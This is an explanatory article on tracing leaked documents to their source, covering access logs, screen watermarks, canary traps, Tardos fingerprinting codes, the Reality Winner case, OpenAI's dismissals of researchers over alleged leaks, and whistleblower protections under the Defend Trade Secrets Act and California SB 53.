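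The FBI made this kind of mistake with fingerprints in 2004. After the Madrid train bombings, it ran a print from a bag of detonators through its database, and the candidates included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Examiners declared a match, and the authorities held him for two weeks until Spanish police traced the print to another man. A search of a large enough collection will often find something that looks very similar.

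### From 400 viewers to one

Access records can shorten the list of suspects before anyone decodes the mark. Imagine that a news site publishes a photograph of an internal research page that 400 employees have opened. The photograph contains several clues:

| Clue | Employees who remain |
|---|---|
| The log shows who has opened the page | 400 |
| The text matches a version that was online for two days | 46 |
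| It shows a comment that its writer deleted after three hours | 11 |
| The window has a dark background and fills a very wide monitor | 4 |

The records can't narrow the list of suspects to fewer than four people. At least three of them are innocent, and questioning all four would alert the leaker, if the leaker is among them. The decoder then matches the watermark to one of the four, an engineer.

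This agreement is strong evidence that the photograph shows her session. If the decoder had made a mistake and picked one of the 400 at random, it would have picked someone on the shortlist only 1 percent of the time. But the agreement is strong evidence only if the investigator drew up the shortlist without knowing the decoder's result. An investigator who already suspected the engineer could easily keep the clues that fit her and dismiss the rest.

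The shortlist also makes a damaged mark more useful. If only 70 of the 100 bits match, the chance of an accidental match is about 4 percent among 1,000 employees, but about one in 6,000 among a shortlist of four.

If the mark instead pointed to someone outside the shortlist, there would be a mistake somewhere. A clock might be wrong, or someone might have read an exported copy that the log didn't record. The company should find the mistake before it accuses anyone.

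Software can do the first part of this work. According to a report by The Information, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives the text of a news article to a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. This could work even if the leaker retyped the text, but it only identifies people who could have leaked it, and that might be 400 people rather than four. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

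### Why the mark names a session and not a photographer

The mark and the access log both take the engineer's name from her login, so a match between them shows that her account displayed the page, but not who photographed it.

A watermark can identify someone other than the person who took or leaked the photograph. In the San Jose case, it would have identified the husband, although the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California alleges that his wife took the photographs. When someone in a meeting photographs a shared screen, the watermark can identify the presenter instead. A colleague could also use a laptop that its owner left unlocked, or an intruder could control it remotely. An engineer might photograph her screen to show a teammate, who then passes the picture on. Hidden marks could also be forged, though this is less likely than someone using an unlocked laptop.

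Shared access creates a similar problem. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that the company had fired her over accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A watermark would have identified the executive if it took its name from the mailbox, or Wang if it took the name from the login. A company has to know which name its software uses before it relies on a watermark.

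Each further claim about the engineer needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Her account displayed the page | The decoded mark and the session record |
| She was at the screen | Badge records, building cameras, or a login that required her fingerprint |
| She took the photograph | The picture on her phone, a witness or an admission |
| She sent it outside | Messages, uploads or evidence from the recipient |

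A match in the first row is a good reason to interview the engineer and perhaps suspend her access for a few days, but not to dismiss her. Misattribution, or naming the wrong person as the source of a leak, harms an innocent employee and leaves the real leaker in place with less reason to worry.

### Canary traps

Retyping a page removes every visual mark but keeps the wording. In a canary trap, a name popularized by the novelist Tom Clancy, a company gives each recipient slightly different wording and waits to see which version leaks. One copy might say that a training run "failed early" and another that it "stopped early". Every two-way choice doubles the number of possible versions, so ten choices can distinguish up to 1,024 recipients:

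2^10 = 1,024

If the company used all 1,024 versions, it would have no protection against errors. Someone who retyped the page and changed "failed" to "stopped" would turn one recipient's version into another's. Twenty choices give more than a million possible versions, so if only 400 were in use, a random version would have about a one in 2,600 chance of belonging to a recipient.

A short quotation weakens the trap because it contains only some of the choices. Four choices would narrow 400 recipients to about 25. A leaker who summarizes the page in her own words removes the choices, unless the company has varied a fact or a number that she repeats.

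The best-known trap to reach a court used false stories rather than varied wording. Coleen Rooney, the wife of an English footballer, suspected that someone was passing her private Instagram posts to The Sun. She posted several invented stories that only one follower's account could see, and they appeared in the newspaper. In 2019 she publicly named the account as Rebekah Vardy's. The trap had identified the account, but not who had passed on the information. Vardy sued for libel and lost in 2022. The judge found that Vardy's agent had probably passed the information to the newspaper, and that Vardy had known and approved.

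Elon Musk reportedly had less success with an early trap at Tesla. He sent employees slightly different versions of a memo, but an executive who didn't know about the trap forwarded his own copy to everyone. Anyone could then leak the executive's version without being identified by it.

### Colluding recipients and Tardos's codes

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the wording differs and mix the versions, taking some phrases from each. Two randomly chosen ten-choice versions differ in five places on average, which allows 2^5 = 32 mixtures, including the recipients' own two versions. If the company has issued all 1,024 versions, each of the other 30 belongs to someone innocent.

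Defences against collusion rely on the marking assumption, which Amiri explains in a thesis on fingerprinting codes. Under this assumption, the leaked copy matches the colluders' copies wherever those copies all agree, because comparing them doesn't reveal a mark there.

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos used this assumption in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* to design a code that resists collusion. It works as follows:

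1. For each marked phrase, the company secretly picks a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1. Each recipient gets version 1 of the phrase with probability *p*, and otherwise gets version 0.
2. When a copy leaks, the company looks at the phrases where it contains version 1. A recipient whose own copy had version 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one whose copy had version 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.
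3. The company adds up the points and accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

If *p* is 0.1, for example, a recipient with the rare version gains three points and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders' scores tend to rise because the leaked phrases came from their copies.

Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, give the original length as:

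m = 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

Here *m* is the number of two-way choices, *c* is the largest number of colluders the code has to resist, and ε limits the chance of accusing any particular innocent recipient. The brackets mean rounding up. However the colluders mix their copies, the code keeps that chance below ε and will very probably identify at least one colluder, though not necessarily all of them. No code made of two-way choices can completely rule out a false accusation when recipients collude.

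The price of this guarantee is length. For 400 recipients and a total risk of 1 percent, ε is one in 40,000, and ln(40,000) rounds up to 11. Tardos's proof applies to codes for at least seven colluders, which gives:

100 × 7² × 11 = 53,900 choices

If a writer could vary 20 phrases on each page, the document would need almost 2,700 pages. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, shortened the code by a factor of about four, and Škorić and colleagues shortened it by a factor of about five in typical cases, which still leaves more than 500 pages. Tardos also proved that the required length grows with the square of the number of colluders, so a better design can't remove the problem.

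Such codes make more sense for films and music. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video watermark at about seven bits a minute. A two-hour film therefore holds only 840 bits, but its owner can gather evidence from many pirated films. An AI company could do the same with an employee who leaks for years, but not when it has only a single page. Colluders who rewrite the page in their own words also break the marking assumption.

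### Reality Winner's printout

The best-documented case of tracing a leaked page to a person is that of Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA) who sent a classified report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. She leaked a paper copy rather than a photograph of a screen, but the investigation followed the same order.

FBI agent Garrick (2017) gives the account in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*. Winner printed the report on 9 May, four days after the agency published it internally. On 30 May the news outlet contacted the agency about an upcoming story and provided a copy of the document. The agency noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An audit showed that six people had printed the report, and a search of their desk computers found that only Winner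 had exchanged email with the outlet. The agency told the FBI on 1 June. Two days later, Winner admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report and mailed it. She later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of more than five years.

The email contact was weak evidence on its own. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, the messages were a request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation. If one employee in 50 had some innocent contact with the outlet, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one of five innocent people had such contact. Among 400 viewers, about eight people would have had it. The emails were useful because the print records had already reduced the suspects to six. Winner's admission then settled the question.

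Garrick's affidavit relies on the creases, the print audit, the email and the admission. It doesn't mention the printer marks for which many people remember the case. Some colour printers add tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. After The Intercept published a scan of the report, outside security researchers decoded its dots, which gave a print date of 9 May. The dots could also have led investigators to the printer, but it is unclear whether the agency ever read them.

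There seems to be no public court record of a watermark on a photographed screen leading investigators to the leaker or to the wrong person. Digimarc doesn't credit a watermark with finding the culprit in any of its seven stories, which is telling because the company had every reason to include such a case. Successful and mistaken identifications may both be recorded only in private personnel files.

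### OpenAI's leak inquiry

The most relevant recent leak dispute at an AI company doesn't seem to involve a watermark. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, says the inquiry began after a September article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats.

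The researchers deny being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's new designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also say they communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports OpenAI's explanation that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which is a different accusation from being the source of a particular article. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

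Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. An employee who doesn't know which message or document is at issue can't offer an innocent explanation, so the company loses its best chance to discover that it has blamed the wrong person.

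### Spies and whistleblowers

A watermark identifies a spy the same way it identifies an employee reporting a danger. The law distinguishes between them mainly by what they disclose and to whom.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives individuals, including contractors, immunity under federal and state trade secret law. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access to material. It also doesn't forbid an employer from dismissing her, though other laws may.

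It is less clear whether the immunity covers taking the photograph as well as handing it over. Pepper Hamilton (2019) raises the same question about an employee who takes documents and then claims immunity. The statute protects "disclosure", while the separate offence of trade secret theft expressly includes photographing a secret without authorization. Theft also requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which a genuine whistleblower would usually lack, but an employer could still bring a civil claim. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* reports that a federal court applied the immunity in 2018 to a dismissed manager who had given alleged secrets to her attorney under a court order. The ruling therefore offers limited reassurance to someone acting without such an order.

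California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, protects employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's safety rules to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Developers may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to silence them. But most of the protection applies only to a "covered employee". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), this means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training speed and notices a danger might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers her only if she reports a suspected violation of law.

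The danger also has to be extreme. Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. An employee who photographs worrying test results may not know whether the results point to a risk that large.

Employers can argue that they have to identify the photographer before they can learn her motive, and that a thief could always claim to be a whistleblower. The protected routes reduce the conflict, because if an employee gives a watermarked photograph to the attorney general in confidence, her employer will probably never see it and so couldn't decode the watermark.

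The opposing argument is that some warnings need to reach outside experts or the public, and neither law protects an employee who goes to them. The company also investigates the leak and decides the punishment, even when the leaked page concerns its own conduct. KJZZ reported that Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI says one of its research leaders told staff in a memo, before the three went public, that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

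OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He had earlier sent board members a memo warning that the company's protection of algorithmic secrets was "egregiously insufficient". According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he says the company then searched his digital records, and that the document it accused him of leaking was a brainstorming paper he had checked for sensitive information. OpenAI says it disagrees with many of his claims about its work.

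The employers' argument is convincing for confidential reports to officials, but weaker for safety discussions with outside evaluators, because those are part of the job at some companies. A company can reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing which outside groups employees may talk to and what they may share. It can also require someone outside the security team to approve each watermark decoding, which would make it harder to use the technique against a critic.

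A watermark can also defeat an anonymous reporting channel. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide one for concerns about catastrophic risks, with monthly updates to the person who reported, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If an employee attaches a photograph of her screen, anyone with the decoder may be able to identify her. The company should forbid investigators to decode images from that channel, and warn employees that a visible or hidden mark could reveal who they are. It could also let them cite a document by its title instead of sending a picture.
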